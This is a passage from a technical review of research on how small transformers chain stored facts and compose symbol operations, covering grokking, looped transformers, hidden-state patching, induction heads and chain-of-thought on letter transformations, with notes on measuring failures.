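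The researchers found a two-part circuit, or path of connected computations. In the first five layers, the network looks up Carlos's doctor and stores "Dina" at the position of "doctor". It also keeps the relation "birthplace" at that word's position. In the last three layers, it uses both to look up Dina's birthplace.

The logit lens showed the bridge entity in layer 5 both before and after grokking, but before grokking, replacing the layer 5 state had little effect on the answer. The network had apparently memorised most trained chains as direct links from the three input tokens to the answer. The effect grew considerably during grokking, which suggests that the second lookup was forming.

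Wang and colleagues explain the change by how much the network has to store. To memorise everything at a ratio of 7.2, it must store 40,000 single facts and 273,600 chains. The two-step circuit needs at most two copies of each single fact, or 80,000 entries. Training included weight decay, a penalty on large weights, which favours the solution that stores less. Stronger weight decay made grokking faster, which fits this explanation. Counting stored facts is only a rough way to compare the two solutions, but it also explains why a higher ratio of chains speeds up learning, since each additional chain increases the storage needed for memorising and barely changes what the circuit needs.

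The circuit also explains the failure on Ana's question. The last three layers need their own copy of a fact only if training uses it as a second step. The network can answer "Ben, birthplace" as a single fact with its lower layers, so training doesn't lead it to store the fact higher up. On Ana's question, it finds Ben but has no copy of his birthplace in the last three layers. Wang and colleagues confirmed that the layer-5 states in out-of-distribution questions still encode the bridge entity (here, Ben) and the second relation (birthplace), as they do in questions the network answers correctly.

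### Testing the explanation

If the failure is in the second lookup, a chain should work when its first fact is out-of-distribution and its second is in-distribution, and fail when the order is reversed. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this with a similar eight-layer transformer in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*. Accuracy rose when only the first fact was out-of-distribution, though later and less completely than on fully in-distribution chains, and stayed near chance when the second fact was out-of-distribution. Jiaran Ye and colleagues had found the same asymmetry in 2025.

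To try to supply the missing part directly, Zhang and colleagues took the normally trained model and trained only its upper layers further, on out-of-distribution single facts. They presented each fact as a pair of hidden states for the entity and the relation, the form in which the upper layers receive them in a chain. Accuracy on the chains that had failed improved substantially, although this extra training included no chains. This improvement is the most direct evidence that the second lookup is the bottleneck.

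Their measurements also show that, for single facts, a linear map could predict the final hidden state almost perfectly from the layer-5 state. The lower layers had already found the answer, so the upper layers only had to learn to convert it into an output. In chains, the same prediction was much less accurate, because the upper layers still had to bring in the bridge entity from another position.

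The network may also fail because it finds the bridge entity too late to use it, as Kohli, Parthasarathy and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Loop, Think, & Generalize*. In their own eight-layer transformer, they could read the bridge entity around layer 5 for in-distribution chains, but only from layer 7 onwards for out-of-distribution chains. This differs from what Wang and colleagues saw in layer 5. The delay can't be the whole explanation, because Zhang and colleagues' model could use an out-of-distribution first fact when the second fact was in-distribution.

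### Why comparing two facts works

Wang and colleagues also trained transformers to compare two entities. They invented 1,000 entities with 20 attributes each and gave each attribute one of 20 ordered values. The model learned single facts such as "Ana's age is 34" and comparisons such as "in age, Ana is younger than Ben". The training data contained all the single facts, but its comparisons used only a random 90% of them.

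As with chains, the model learned the rule long after it had fitted the training data. But this time it also answered comparisons between two out-of-distribution facts. These questions were as new to the model as Ana's question about her teacher's birthplace, since it had seen both facts only as single statements.

The difference is that the network can look up both facts at the same time. Causal tracing showed that the lower layers retrieve Ana's age at the position of "Ana" and Ben's at the position of "Ben", and the upper layers compare the two values. The network also retrieves single facts in the lower layers, so an out-of-distribution fact is already stored where the network looks it up for a comparison. The upper layers don't have to store anything new about Ana or Ben. They only compare values, and 20 values make just 400 ordered pairs, however many entities there are.

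### Using the same layers twice

If the chain fails because the upper layers lack a copy of the second fact, using the same weights for both lookups should help. Wang and colleagues tried this by sharing weights between the first four and last four layers of their model. The model then began to answer out-of-distribution chains, although it learned them much more slowly than in-distribution ones.

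Kohli and colleagues studied this design, known as a looped or recurrent-depth transformer, on a graph of the same size with the same number of training chains. The model applies one block of four layers *R* times, each time to the hidden states from the previous pass:

$$h^{(r+1)} = f_\theta\bigl(h^{(r)}\bigr),\qquad r = 0,\dots,R-1$$

With *R* = 1, the model is an ordinary four-layer transformer, and it failed on every out-of-distribution chain. When it ran its four layers twice, it learned to answer these chains after about 7,000 epochs, and when it ran them four times, after about 2,000. It first memorised the training set, then learned unseen in-distribution chains, and began to answer out-of-distribution chains correctly only once it was nearly perfect on the in-distribution ones. An ordinary eight-layer model, which uses as much computation as the two-pass version, never reached that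 last stage, so extra depth helped with out-of-distribution chains only when the layers shared weights.

But shared weights are not always enough. In *DiscoLoop*, Fu, Guo and colleagues (2026) used a harder test with two graphs that had the same 50 relations but separate sets of 500 entities. They trained a two-pass model on all the single facts from both graphs but on chains from only one graph. No entity in the other graph had been a bridge during training, whereas most entities had in Wang and colleagues' design. The model got 71.1% of the unseen chains right in the graph with trained chains and 8.3% in the other.

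The failures came from the form in which the bridge entity reached the second pass. The model could recall each individual fact in one pass, and after the first pass of a chain the logit lens gave the correct bridge a probability of almost exactly 1 in both graphs, so neither the facts nor the bridge was missing. But a single fact starts from the entity's vocabulary vector, while the second pass of a chain starts from a hidden state that points in a rather different direction. Fu and colleagues compared the two vectors using cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors in the same direction and 0 for vectors at right angles. The average was 0.33 in the graph with trained chains and 0.27 in the other.

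They then corrected the hidden state without retraining the model. Between the two passes, they mixed in the vocabulary vector *w* of the entity that the logit lens ranked first:

$$h' = (1-\alpha)\,h + \alpha\,\text{Norm}(w)$$

With α = 0.1, accuracy in the graph without trained chains rose from 8.3% to 25.9%. With α around 0.5, it was close to 100% in both graphs. The model already had the information it needed, but it failed because its two passes represented the same entity differently. Fu and colleagues built the correction into a new architecture, DiscoLoop, which was almost perfectly accurate on both graphs. DiscoLoop also got about 95% of out-of-distribution chains right when the facts were written as English sentences.

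The difference in cosine similarity may be an internal signature, but the published values are averages for the two graphs, so they don't show whether the difference holds for individual questions.

These repairs also depend on how the model is trained. Most of these studies train only on the final answer, whereas language models learn to predict every token. In *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training*, Zhang and Chen (2026) turned the two-graph task into short sentences and tried both kinds of training. An ordinary transformer, a looped one and DiscoLoop all scored at most 1.2% on out-of-distribution chains with either kind.

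Zhang and Chen therefore designed a family of looped models called Baton, which feed the bridge into the second pass as a vocabulary vector in a separate slot. When trained on the answer alone, two of the three versions got 98 to 100% of these chains right. When trained on every token, one of those two never learned them. The token after "Ana's teacher's" is a relation such as "birthplace", so training pushed the hidden state at that point towards predicting a relation, when it needed to hold Ben. The other of the two avoids this conflict, but its accuracy peaked at 78% on average and then fell, ending between 14% and 86% in different runs. During the decline it could still recall both facts, but the second step again failed.

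### Confidence on longer chains

Most of these experiments count only right and wrong answers, but Kohli and colleagues also looked at how strongly looped models prefer the right answer on chains of more than two facts. They used a smaller graph with 200 entities and 10 relations and gradually lengthened the training chains. A model trained with eight passes learned chains of up to 16 facts. With more passes at test time, it could answer chains of up to 24.

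They measured the logit margin, which is the correct entity's score before softmax minus the highest score of any other token. The margin rose with each pass until it peaked, then declined, so too many passes made the answer worse. The peak was lower for longer chains. This suggests that the models become less certain as a chain gets longer, but the margin can't serve as a warning, because calculating it requires the correct answer. The comparison is also between chains of different lengths, so it doesn't show whether a model is less confident about Ana's question than about Carlos's.

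Entropy measures how widely the output probabilities are spread, and it can be calculated without knowing the correct answer. Kohli and colleagues used it to decide when the model should stop. They found that an earlier method, which stopped as soon as another pass hardly changed the output, often stopped too early, while the probabilities were still spread over many entities. They got better results by also waiting until the entropy was low, so at least in these models, entropy helped indicate whether the computation had finished.

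### Real chaining or a shortcut

A correct answer to an unseen chain does not prove that the model looked up both facts. In an early version of their experiment, Kohli and colleagues trained a model on chains of up to 40 facts, and it got high accuracy on chains of 80. But when they replaced its hidden states one at a time, only those near the end of the chain had much effect. In the graph of facts they used, the last few relations often nearly determined the answer, so the model could ignore the rest. They removed this shortcut by rebuilding the graph so that no relation led two entities to the same target.

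The same doubt applies to a repair that changes only the training data. In *Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge*, Lin, Chen and Xu (2025) trained transformers on single facts but no chains. They argue that nothing in such data requires "Ben" as an answer and "Ben" as an input to have related representations. To test this, they took the hidden state that encoded the answer "Ben" to "Ana, teacher" and substituted it for "Ben" in "Ben, birthplace". The model did not give the right answer. They then added the identity bridge, a training example for each bridge entity that maps it to itself, such as "Ben → Ben".

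With these examples, the models answered nearly all unseen chains in the simplest version of the task, which has one first relation and one second relation. As Lin and colleagues increased the number of first relations to nine, accuracy fell steadily in GPT-2 and in three newer designs.

They explain both results with a simplified model in which each input token adds its own score to every possible answer:

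$$z = w_{\text{Ana}} + w_{\text{teacher}} + w_{\text{birthplace}}$$

Here *w* is a token's list of scores. Ben's list has to give high scores to "Ben", because of the identity bridge, and to "Lima", because of the fact about his birthplace. Ana's list has to give a high score to "Ben", because he is her teacher. Training tends towards solutions in which such lists share a pattern, so Ana's list also gives "Lima" a high score. The list for "birthplace" raises the scores of all places, and "Lima" then has the highest score. Lin and colleagues prove that, for the simplest version of the task with many entities, this model answers every unseen chain correctly with the identity bridge and incorrectly without it.

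This is a direct link from Ana to Lima, and the model never looks up Ben's birthplace. GPT-2's scores showed a similar pattern, and as the task grew, its accuracy fell in much the same way, so Lin and colleagues conclude that ordinary transformers tend to use this shortcut too. The simplified model also shows why the shortcut fails. If Ana's teacher, doctor and sister come from three different cities, all three get high scores in her list. The list for "teacher" is the same whoever the question is about, so it can't select the right city for each person.

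Venuto and Venuto (2026), in *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers*, claim to have achieved real chaining in an ordinary transformer, also by changing only the training data. They kept the trained in-distribution chains and added a second copy of every single fact, with a placeholder token in front:

| | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single fact | Ben | birthplace | | Lima |
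| Single fact, new format | placeholder | Ben | birthplace | Lima |
| Chain | Ana | teacher | birthplace | Lima |

In a chain, the model finds Ben at position 2 and looks up his birthplace at position 3. The new format puts Ben and "birthplace" at those same positions without showing the model any more chains. On a graph with 200 entities and 20 relations, the model eventually answered all the out-of-distribution chains correctly with the new format, while its accuracy stayed near zero without it.

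Venuto and Venuto then removed parts of this training data to see which parts mattered. When they used the new format only for out-of-distribution facts, the model failed on out-of-distribution chains, so the position of the facts was not enough. When they used it for all the in-distribution facts but only some of the out-of-distribution ones, the model learned some of the out-of-distribution chains. When they used it for all facts but removed the trained chains, the model learned neither kind of chain. They conclude that the model learns the chaining rule from the in-distribution examples, and that the shared format connects that rule to the out-of-distribution facts.

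Venuto and Venuto also tried a version of the identity bridge without trained chains, and accuracy was zero on both kinds of chain. This supports their view that the new format works differently but does not contradict Lin and colleagues, whose method was already getting worse with nine first relations and one second relation, whereas Venuto and Venuto's graph has 20 relations that can occur in either step. With that many relations, a simple additive shortcut is also unlikely to explain their success. Each entity starts 400 chains, but the graph has only 200 possible answers, so a general preference for some answers could not give the right one for each pair of relations.

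The result is less certain for larger graphs. On a graph with Wang and colleagues' 2,000 entities and 200 relations, the model using the new format had not reached full accuracy by the end of training. Using the format for only some of the out-of-distribution facts no longer helped. Venuto and Venuto expect longer training to close the gap, but they lacked the computing resources to test this. Their small graph has only about 200 chains of two out-of-distribution facts, so the perfect score on it also comes from a small test.

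All their evidence is about accuracy, which doesn't always show how a model gets its answers. He, Zhang and colleagues (2026) showed this in *Is Grokking Worthwhile?*, using transformers that share weights between layers. In one version, they added training chains that used out-of-distribution facts as the second step but never as the first. The accuracy curve looked like ordinary grokking, but the logit lens did not show the bridge entity in the middle layers, although it had in models trained without the added chains. They call this "fake grokking".

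He and colleagues then trained the models further on 2,000 new facts, together with 8,000 old facts and the chains that join them. The fake-grokked model memorised the new facts but could not combine them with old ones. The model that did find bridge entities could immediately chain a new fact with an old one if the new fact came first. When the new fact came second, it found the right bridge entity but still got the answer wrong until it had either another long period of training or many more examples.

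Accuracy alone therefore can't show which kind of solution Venuto and Venuto's model found, and they did not trace its hidden states. To help decide, an experimenter could replace the hidden state that holds Ben in Ana's question with one that holds Dina. If the model looks up the second fact from that state, its answer should change from Lima to Oslo.

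## The hidden state between the two facts when chaining fails

Researchers can test whether a network uses the bridge entity by putting one question's hidden state into another question and checking whether the answer changes to match. Ye, Yao and colleagues (2025) ran many such swaps in *How does Transformer Learn Implicit Reasoning?*. They also examined the hidden states on chains that the network got wrong, which directly tests whether a failed combination looks different inside the network.

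### Three phases of training

Ye and colleagues used the same kind of data and the same eight-layer design as Wang and colleagues. They tested chains separately according to which step used an out-of-distribution fact. In the examples below, Ana's teacher and Hugo's boss are both Ben. The facts about Ana's teacher and Ben's birthplace never occur in a training chain, but the other facts do.

| First fact | Second fact | Example | Outcome for unseen chains |
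|---|---|---|---|
| In-distribution | In-distribution | Hugo, boss, employer | Learned |
| Out-of-distribution | In-distribution | Ana, teacher, employer | Learned last |
| In-distribution | Out-of-distribution | Hugo, boss, birthplace | Never learned |
| Out-of-distribution | Out-of-distribution | Ana, teacher, birthplace | Never learned |

Training went through three phases. In the memorisation phase, the network fitted its training data. In the in-distribution phase, it learned to answer unseen chains of two in-distribution facts, as Wang and colleagues' network had after memorising its own training data. In the cross-distribution phase, it also learned to answer chains that start from an out-of-distribution fact. This took much longer, and Ye and colleagues trained some models for up to three weeks.

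They then changed the training data to find out why the second step is harder. They removed every training chain that used certain facts as the second step, but kept chains that used them as the first. The network failed on unseen chains that needed these facts second and did as well as before on the others. It failed in the same way when training also included the facts as single statements. So a fact has to occur in the training chains in the same role it has in the new chain. The network also learned a chain earlier if its second fact had been the second step of more training chains.

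Single facts were less important. A network trained only on chains still learned to answer unseen in-distribution chains, though it took longer.

### Following an inserted entity

Wang and colleagues used causal tracing to count how often replacing a hidden state changes the answer. But the answer can change simply because the replacement disrupts the computation. Ye and colleagues used a stricter test, cross-query semantic patching, in which the replacement must produce one particular new answer. Suppose that Ben's employer is Gita and, as before, Carlos's doctor is Dina and Dina's employer is Femi.

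1. The experimenter runs "Carlos, doctor, birthplace" and records the hidden state at "doctor" in one layer.
2. The experimenter runs "Hugo, boss, employer". The bridge entity is Ben, so the normal answer is Gita.
3. The experimenter runs the second question again, but replaces the state at "boss" with the recorded state from the same layer.
4. If the network now answers "Femi", the inserted state has worked as "Dina" in a question that has nothing to do with Carlos.

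Any other answer counts as a failure. Ye and colleagues repeated this for many pairs of questions at every layer and token position. The swaps worked mainly at the first relation in the middle layers, and the researchers used layer 5 for later measurements. In the memorisation phase, swaps almost never worked at any position. This fits Wang and colleagues' finding that the network at first stores chains as direct links from the input to the answer.

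Ye and colleagues swapped states from in-distribution facts in both later phases, but swapped states from out-of-distribution facts only in the cross-distribution phase, when the network could already use them. So these swaps don't show what happens to the state at "teacher" in Ana's question while the network still gets it wrong.

### Readable but not used

Ye and colleagues checked in two ways whether the correct bridge entity could be read from the layer-5 state. In direct reading, they applied the logit lens to the state. In reading after a full run, they inserted the state into a randomly chosen question at the same position, let the remaining layers process it, and decoded the result.

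| Share of states from which the bridge entity was readable | Memorisation | In-distribution phase | Cross-distribution phase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct reading, in-distribution facts | 92.1% | 98.8% | 99.9% |
| Direct reading, out-of-distribution facts | 67.7% | 81.3% | 99.8% |
| After a full run, in-distribution facts | 97.1% | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| After a full run, out-of-distribution facts | 83.7% | 98.6% | 99.7% |

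In the phase shown in the middle column, the network still fails on "Ana, teacher, employer", although it has learned to use Ben's employer as a second step. For out-of-distribution facts, the bridge entity was still directly readable with the logit lens in 81.3% of cases. If the network could use every readable bridge entity, it should have answered about four fifths of these chains correctly.

The high rates are less surprising because each hidden state depends only on the tokens up to its position. The state at "teacher" is therefore the same in "Ana, teacher" and in "Ana, teacher, employer". Training on the single fact teaches the network to output "Ben" at that point, so being able to read "Ben" from the state after a full run mostly confirms that the network has learned the single fact.

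In the in-distribution phase, the difference in readability between the two kinds of fact was 17.5 percentage points for direct reading and 1.3 points for reading after a full run. Ye and colleagues write that there was no significant difference, but they report no statistical test. Even with just 100 states of each kind, a 17.5-point difference would be more than four standard errors from zero. That difference disappeared by the cross-distribution phase, when the network had learned to use the out-of-distribution facts. Direct readability therefore increased along with success for these facts, so the paper's broader claim that readability and success are unrelated is too strong. The table supports the narrower claim that a readable bridge entity isn't enough for a correct answer.

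The 17.5-point difference would still make a poor warning sign. A detector that raised an alarm whenever the correct bridge entity was unreadable would flag 18.7% of the out-of-distribution states and 1.2% of the in-distribution ones, for an AUROC of about 59%. It would also require the correct bridge entity as input. A score based on the probabilities the logit lens gives for each entity might separate the two kinds of state better, but Ye and colleagues report only how often the reading was correct.

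A network can also succeed when the bridge entity is not readable. In another experiment, Ye and colleagues removed all in-distribution single facts but kept the chains and the out-of-distribution facts. Early in training, the network could answer some of the removed facts, so its state at "doctor" must have produced "Dina" as an output. It later lost this ability, while its accuracy on unseen chains kept rising. Apparently, it had come to represent "Dina" in a form that its upper layers could use but that no longer produced the word.

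Chang, Park and colleagues also found that states for the same intermediate result can resemble each other without resembling that result's vocabulary vector, so the logit lens can miss them (*Characterizing Pattern Matching and Its Limits on Compositional Task Structures*, 2025).

Outside language, too, how accurately information can be read from a network's state does not show whether the network uses it. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, studied a network trained to count the objects in an image. For each layer, they trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to read the total count from the network's state at one object. In the middle layers the probe was not very accurate, but replacing that state with one from an image with a different count could change the network's answer. In the final layers the probe was over 90% accurate, but replacing the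 state had no effect.

### How closely states for the same entity agree

Since readability did not explain success, Ye and colleagues asked whether the network represents an entity the same way whenever it is the bridge. Carlos's doctor and Elif's sister are both Dina, so the layer-5 states at "doctor" and "sister" should then be similar. The researchers measured this with cosine similarity, which ignores the vectors' norms.

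For each bridge entity, let *h*₁ to *h*ₙ be the states from in-distribution facts and *c* their average. Let *g*₁ to *g*ₘ be the states from out-of-distribution facts. Then

$$\text{cohesion} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\cos(h_i, c), \qquad \text{alignment} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\cos(g_j, c)$$

Suppose the in-distribution states for Dina are (2, 1) and (1, 2), and her one out-of-distribution state is (2, −1). The average of the in-distribution states is (1.5, 1.5). Cohesion is 0.95 and alignment is 0.32, so the out-of-distribution state points in a rather different direction from the others.

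Ye and colleagues averaged both scores over all bridge entities at many points in training. Cohesion rose together with accuracy on unseen in-distribution chains. Alignment rose later, together with accuracy on chains that start from an out-of-distribution fact. A two-dimensional plot of the states for one entity showed the same sequence. The states were scattered at first, then the in-distribution ones formed a tight cluster, and finally the out-of-distribution ones joined it.

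The two scores are not directly comparable. Each in-distribution state is compared with an average that includes it, so cohesion is above zero even for unrelated states. An entity has about 19 in-distribution facts pointing to it, and 19 vectors at right angles to each other would have a cohesion of 0.23. Each entity also has only about one out-of-distribution fact pointing to it, so its alignment score depends on very few states.

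Neither score compares hidden states for different entities. If all the hidden states came to point in similar directions, both scores would rise, even though the states for Dina would be no easier to distinguish from those for Ben. Chang and colleagues avoid this problem by subtracting the average cosine between states for different intermediate results from the average cosine between states for the same one.

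They trained a similar network on two-step chains only, and compared test chains by how much evidence the training data gave for them. For example, each relation that leads to the same answer after "Carlos, doctor" as after "Elif, sister" in the training data is evidence that the two beginnings are interchangeable. The network learned chains with more such evidence earlier, and their hidden states formed clearer clusters. Test chains that required a step absent from training formed no clusters, and accuracy on them stayed at chance. However, the steps were random, so the missing ones could not be inferred from the training data, whereas the network in Ye and colleagues' experiment had learned that Ana's teacher is Ben.

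Ye and colleagues describe clustering as necessary for success but not sufficient. Two further experiments support the claim that it is not sufficient. When they trained a larger network with the design of Qwen2.5-1.5B on the same data, accuracy on in-distribution chains did not closely follow cohesion. Accuracy also did not closely follow cohesion on chains of three facts, where cohesion levelled off early and accuracy rose only gradually. A network can evidently represent Dina consistently before it learns to look up her employer from that representation. Alignment followed accuracy more closely. In the larger network, alignment and accuracy on chains with an out-of-distribution first fact both fluctuated widely but rose and fell together.

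However, clustering by entity is not always necessary. In one of Chang and colleagues' tasks, the second step depends on the intermediate result and also on one of the inputs to the first step. After very long training on nearly all possible combinations, the network got 96% of the unseen ones right, yet its states clustered only when both the intermediate result and that input were the same. Someone who looked only for one cluster per intermediate result would have wrongly expected this network to fail.

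### Whether agreement causes success

Alignment and accuracy may rise together because of a common cause. Ye and colleagues tried to influence alignment by changing the training data. With 80% in-distribution facts, both alignment and accuracy on chains with an out-of-distribution first fact increased. With 50% or 30%, both stayed low, although the network still learned in-distribution chains. When they removed the in-distribution single facts entirely, accuracy on chains with an out-of-distribution first fact stayed near chance. They conclude that in-distribution facts provide a cluster for Ben that the state from "Ana, teacher" can gradually join. But changing the training data could affect accuracy in other ways, so these experiments don't isolate the effect of alignment.

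Results on language-like data fit the idea that the network needs such a cluster. In *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026) kept some individuals out of all training text that combined facts. The model learned to answer new combined questions about other individuals but never about the excluded ones, even with 97% accuracy on single facts. The training text had no combined examples about the excluded individuals that could have formed a cluster, but the result concerns accuracy and does not show how the hidden states were arranged.

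Zhang and colleagues came closer to isolating the cause by changing only the hidden state in a network. They took a training chain such as "Carlos, doctor, employer" and replaced the layer-5 state at "doctor" with a state for Dina from another single fact. If the two states are interchangeable, the answer should still be "Femi". They also replaced the state at the last relation with one from a chain with a different answer, so that the network could not use an answer already stored there. Accuracy fell when they replaced Dina's state with random noise, so the network did depend on that state.

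States from other in-distribution facts began to work at about the time the network learned unseen in-distribution chains. Those from out-of-distribution facts began to work later, as accuracy improved on chains that start from such facts. For part of training, the upper layers could find Dina's employer from one state for Dina but not from another, even though the second fact was the same. This is good evidence that the form of the first state causes the temporary failure.

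Each swap replaces the whole state vector, including its norm, so the swaps do not show that direction is the decisive property. Fu and colleagues restored accuracy in looped models by mixing in the entity's vocabulary vector, but this also changed more than the direction. A more specific test would rotate the state from "Ana, teacher" towards the average in-distribution state for Ben, keep its norm the same, and check whether the network then gives Ben's employer. If accuracy rose steadily with the angle of rotation, alignment would be the likely cause.

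### Using the measure on a single question

To calculate alignment for Ana's question, an experimenter has to know that the bridge entity is Ben, which layer and position encode him, and which other facts about him occurred in training chains. Ye and colleagues knew all this because they wrote the data. A user of a commercial model usually knows none of it. Someone who already knows that Ana's teacher is Ben could look up Ben's employer instead.

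Some of these requirements could be relaxed. The experimenter could use the logit lens to guess the bridge entity, and in the in-distribution phase the guess would be right for 81.3% of out-of-distribution facts. The experimenter could then average the states from many questions that lead to that entity and use the result as the reference, without knowing which facts were in-distribution. With 95% of facts in-distribution, that average would be close to the one Ye and colleagues used. But they report averages over entities, not an AUROC for individual questions, so we don't know how many errors such a detector would catch.

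*Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) describes a distance score for faulty reasoning that similarly requires a correct solution to the same problem for comparison. *Adversarial Concept Search* (2026) requires less, because it predicts errors on two-hop questions from the model's representations of the separate parts, without using the model's answer to the combined question.

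Even a perfect alignment score would not reveal the failures that remain at the end of training. "Hugo, boss, employer" and "Hugo, boss, birthplace" produce exactly the same hidden state at "boss", because the network has not yet read the last word. No measurement at "boss", whether cosine, norm or the logit lens, can distinguish the two questions, yet the network answers the first correctly and the second incorrectly. Once the network has learned to use out-of-distribution facts as the first step, nearly all the chains it still gets wrong are of this kind.

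A sign of these failures would have to appear at the last relation, where the network combines Ben with "employer" or "birthplace". Zhang and colleagues located that step by blocking information from the first relation to the last. Blocking it in the lower layers made almost no difference, but blocking it in layers 6 to 8 reduced accuracy on chains to nearly zero. An experimenter could therefore compare the states at "employer" and "birthplace" in those layers, across many pairs of questions that begin the same way. Ye and colleagues did not measure whether the network is less confident when it gives the wrong birthplace, but the output probabilities at that position would show this.

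## New sequences of symbol transformations, with and without written steps

A network can chain two facts only if it has stored each one where the next step can use it. Other rules need no stored facts, and copying is the simplest. If a text contains "A B C" and later "A B", the copying rule predicts "C". The rule works equally well for any three tokens.

### How two attention layers copy a sequence

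Song, Xu and Zhong (2024), in *Out-of-distribution generalization via composition*, trained small transformers to copy. Each training sequence had 64 tokens from a vocabulary of 64 and contained the same random segment of 10 to 19 tokens twice, with random tokens around both copies. A few tokens were common and most were rare. To test the networks outside the training distribution, they made all 64 tokens equally common and lengthened the segment to 25 tokens.

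The networks had only attention layers, the parts of a transformer that move information between positions. At each position, an attention head scores all positions up to that one and turns the scores into weights with softmax. It then adds a weighted average of information from those positions to the hidden state.

A network with one attention layer learned only which tokens were common. A network with two layers started the same way, but after about 2,000 training steps its error fell abruptly on both distributions. Song and colleagues attribute its lower final error on the new distribution to the longer segment, which makes the repetition easier to detect. The equal token frequencies may also have helped, because a common token can occur several times in a sequence and be followed by a different token each time.

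The two layers do different jobs. The first-layer head attends to the previous position and adds that token's vector to the current hidden state. For the sequence "A B C D A B", the result is:

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | A | B | C | D | A | B |
| Previous token, added by the first layer | none | A | B | C | D | A |

The second-layer head compares the current token with these added tokens. At position 6 the current token is B, and only position 3 has B as its previous token. The head attends to position 3 and copies its token, C. Researchers call a head that works this way an induction head.

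Let *x* be the vector of the current token and *y* the vector of the token before some other position. The first layer writes *y* into the hidden state with a matrix *W*ₒᵥ, and the second layer compares the two with a matrix *W*_QK:

$$\text{score} = x^\top W_{QK}\,W_{OV}\,y \approx \lambda\, x^\top y$$

The approximation holds because training made the product of the two matrices resemble a multiple of the identity matrix, so the score is high when *x* and *y* are the same vector, whichever token it belongs to. If λ = 5 and the token vectors have length 1 and are at right angles to each other, position 3 scores 5 and the other five score 0, which gives position 3 97% of the attention. If B had not occurred earlier, each of the six positions would get 17%. So in this idealised network, one could tell from the attention weights whether the copying rule applies.

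The network learned the rule only when the training data were varied enough. In another experiment, Song and colleagues took the repeated segments from a fixed pool. Learning slowed as they reduced the pool from 1,000 segments to 750. With fewer than about 740, the network did not learn the rule within 20,000 steps, although it could memorise small pools. All the test tokens had also occurred in training, so these experiments don't show whether the rule works for a token whose vector has barely changed during training.

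Pretrained models also rely on induction heads when a prompt gives familiar things new labels. In one task, the prompt lists objects with their categories, such as sport or animal, and the model must give the category of the last object. Song and colleagues replaced the category names with arbitrary symbols, then disabled the 50 heads that behaved most like induction heads. Accuracy fell much more than when they disabled 50 random heads. With the usual category names, disabling the same 50 heads hardly changed accuracy. The models therefore process the familiar and unfamiliar versions differently, but they do reasonably well on both, so the difference is not a sign of failure.

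Induction heads matter for written reasoning too. Llama2-70B solved 59% of a set of school maths problems by writing out its steps. Its score fell to 1% when Song and colleagues disabled 250 induction heads, but only to 50% when they disabled 250 random heads. They suggest the model has to copy intermediate results from one step to the next. In their main text, they report error rates, accuracy and, for one copying experiment, the average probability of the right token, but no probability or entropy for wrong answers.

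### Two operations on a string of letters

Writing out the steps could make new combinations easier, since the model can do one familiar operation at a time. Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, tested this with two operations. F1 replaces each letter with the one 13 places later in the alphabet, continuing from A after Z. F2 moves the first letter to the end. The model reads a string and two operations, writes the result of the first operation, and then writes the answer. For the string APPL, the correct outputs are:

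| Operations | Written step | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| F1, F1 | NCCY | APPL |
| F1, F2 | NCCY | CCYN |
| F2, F1 | PPLA | CCYN |
| F2, F2 | PPLA | PLAP |

Zhao and colleagues trained small transformers from scratch on some pairs of operations and tested them in four conditions. An output counted as correct only if both the written step and the answer were right.

| Condition | Example of training pairs | Example of test pair | Correct |
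|---|---|---|---|
| Seen | F1 F2 | F1 F2 | 100% |
| Recombined | F1 F2, F2 F1, F2 F2 | F1 F1 | 0.01% |
| Partly new | F1 F1 | F1 F2 | 0% |
| Wholly new | F2 F2 | F1 F1 | 0% |

The partly and wholly new conditions are weak tests of composition. If an operation's label never occurs in training, the model cannot know what it means, and neither could a person given the same examples. The recombined condition is a fairer test. During training, F1 occurred both as the first operation and as the second, so only the pair F1 F1 was new, yet the model almost always failed.

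On F1 F1, the model wrote the intermediate step correctly every time but almost never gave the right answer. Zhao and colleagues explain that it followed the most similar pair from training, F1 F2. For APPL, it would correctly write NCCY and then answer CCYN instead of APPL. In training, F2 always came second when F1 came first, so a model could get every training example right by always applying F2 after F1.

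The few correct answers seem to be coincidences. F1 and F2 both turn ANAN into NANA, for example, so it doesn't matter which one the model applies to that string. The two transformations give the same result for 26 of the 456,976 four-letter strings, or about 0.006%, which fits the observed accuracy of 0.01%.

The opposite mismatch also occurred when Zhao and colleagues trained a model only on F1 F2 and tested it on F2 F1. The model always wrote the wrong step but always gave the right answer. These two operations give the same result in either order, so a model that keeps applying F1 first still reaches the correct answer. To remove this coincidence, they added F3, which reverses the string. Applying F2 and then F3 to APPL gives ALPP, while the opposite order gives PPAL. A model trained on one order and tested on the other got every step and every answer wrong.

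When Zhao and colleagues trained the models further on data that included the unseen pair, examples of that pair generally needed to make up only about 0.015% of the data for accuracy to rise quickly. The models had evidently learned much of what they needed, but not how to apply it to the new pair.

It is unknown how confident the models were in their wrong answers, because Zhao and colleagues scored outputs by exact match and two measures of similarity to the correct text, none of which uses the model's probabilities. One experiment varied the temperature, a number by which a program divides the model's scores before sampling a token. At a temperature near zero, the model almost always produces its top-ranked token. At 1, it samples each token with the probability the model gives it. Results were similar at temperatures from 0.00001 to 1, including on new combinations. If the model had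 been very unsure, its outputs should have varied more at 1. But this is weak evidence of confidence, because when accuracy is already near zero, it can stay there even if the wrong answers change.

A direct measurement would be simple. For APPL, F1 F1 and F1 F2 have the same written step, but the correct answer starts with A for F1 F1 and with C for F1 F2. An experimenter could compare the probability the model gives to C in each case. A much lower probability of C for F1 F1, even when C remains the top choice, would be a warning.

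### What these models show about larger ones

Zhao and colleagues conclude that written reasoning works on data close to the training data and becomes fragile beyond it. They support this with a bound on the expected loss on test data:

$$R_{\text{test}} \le \hat R_{\text{train}} + 2B\Delta + B\sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

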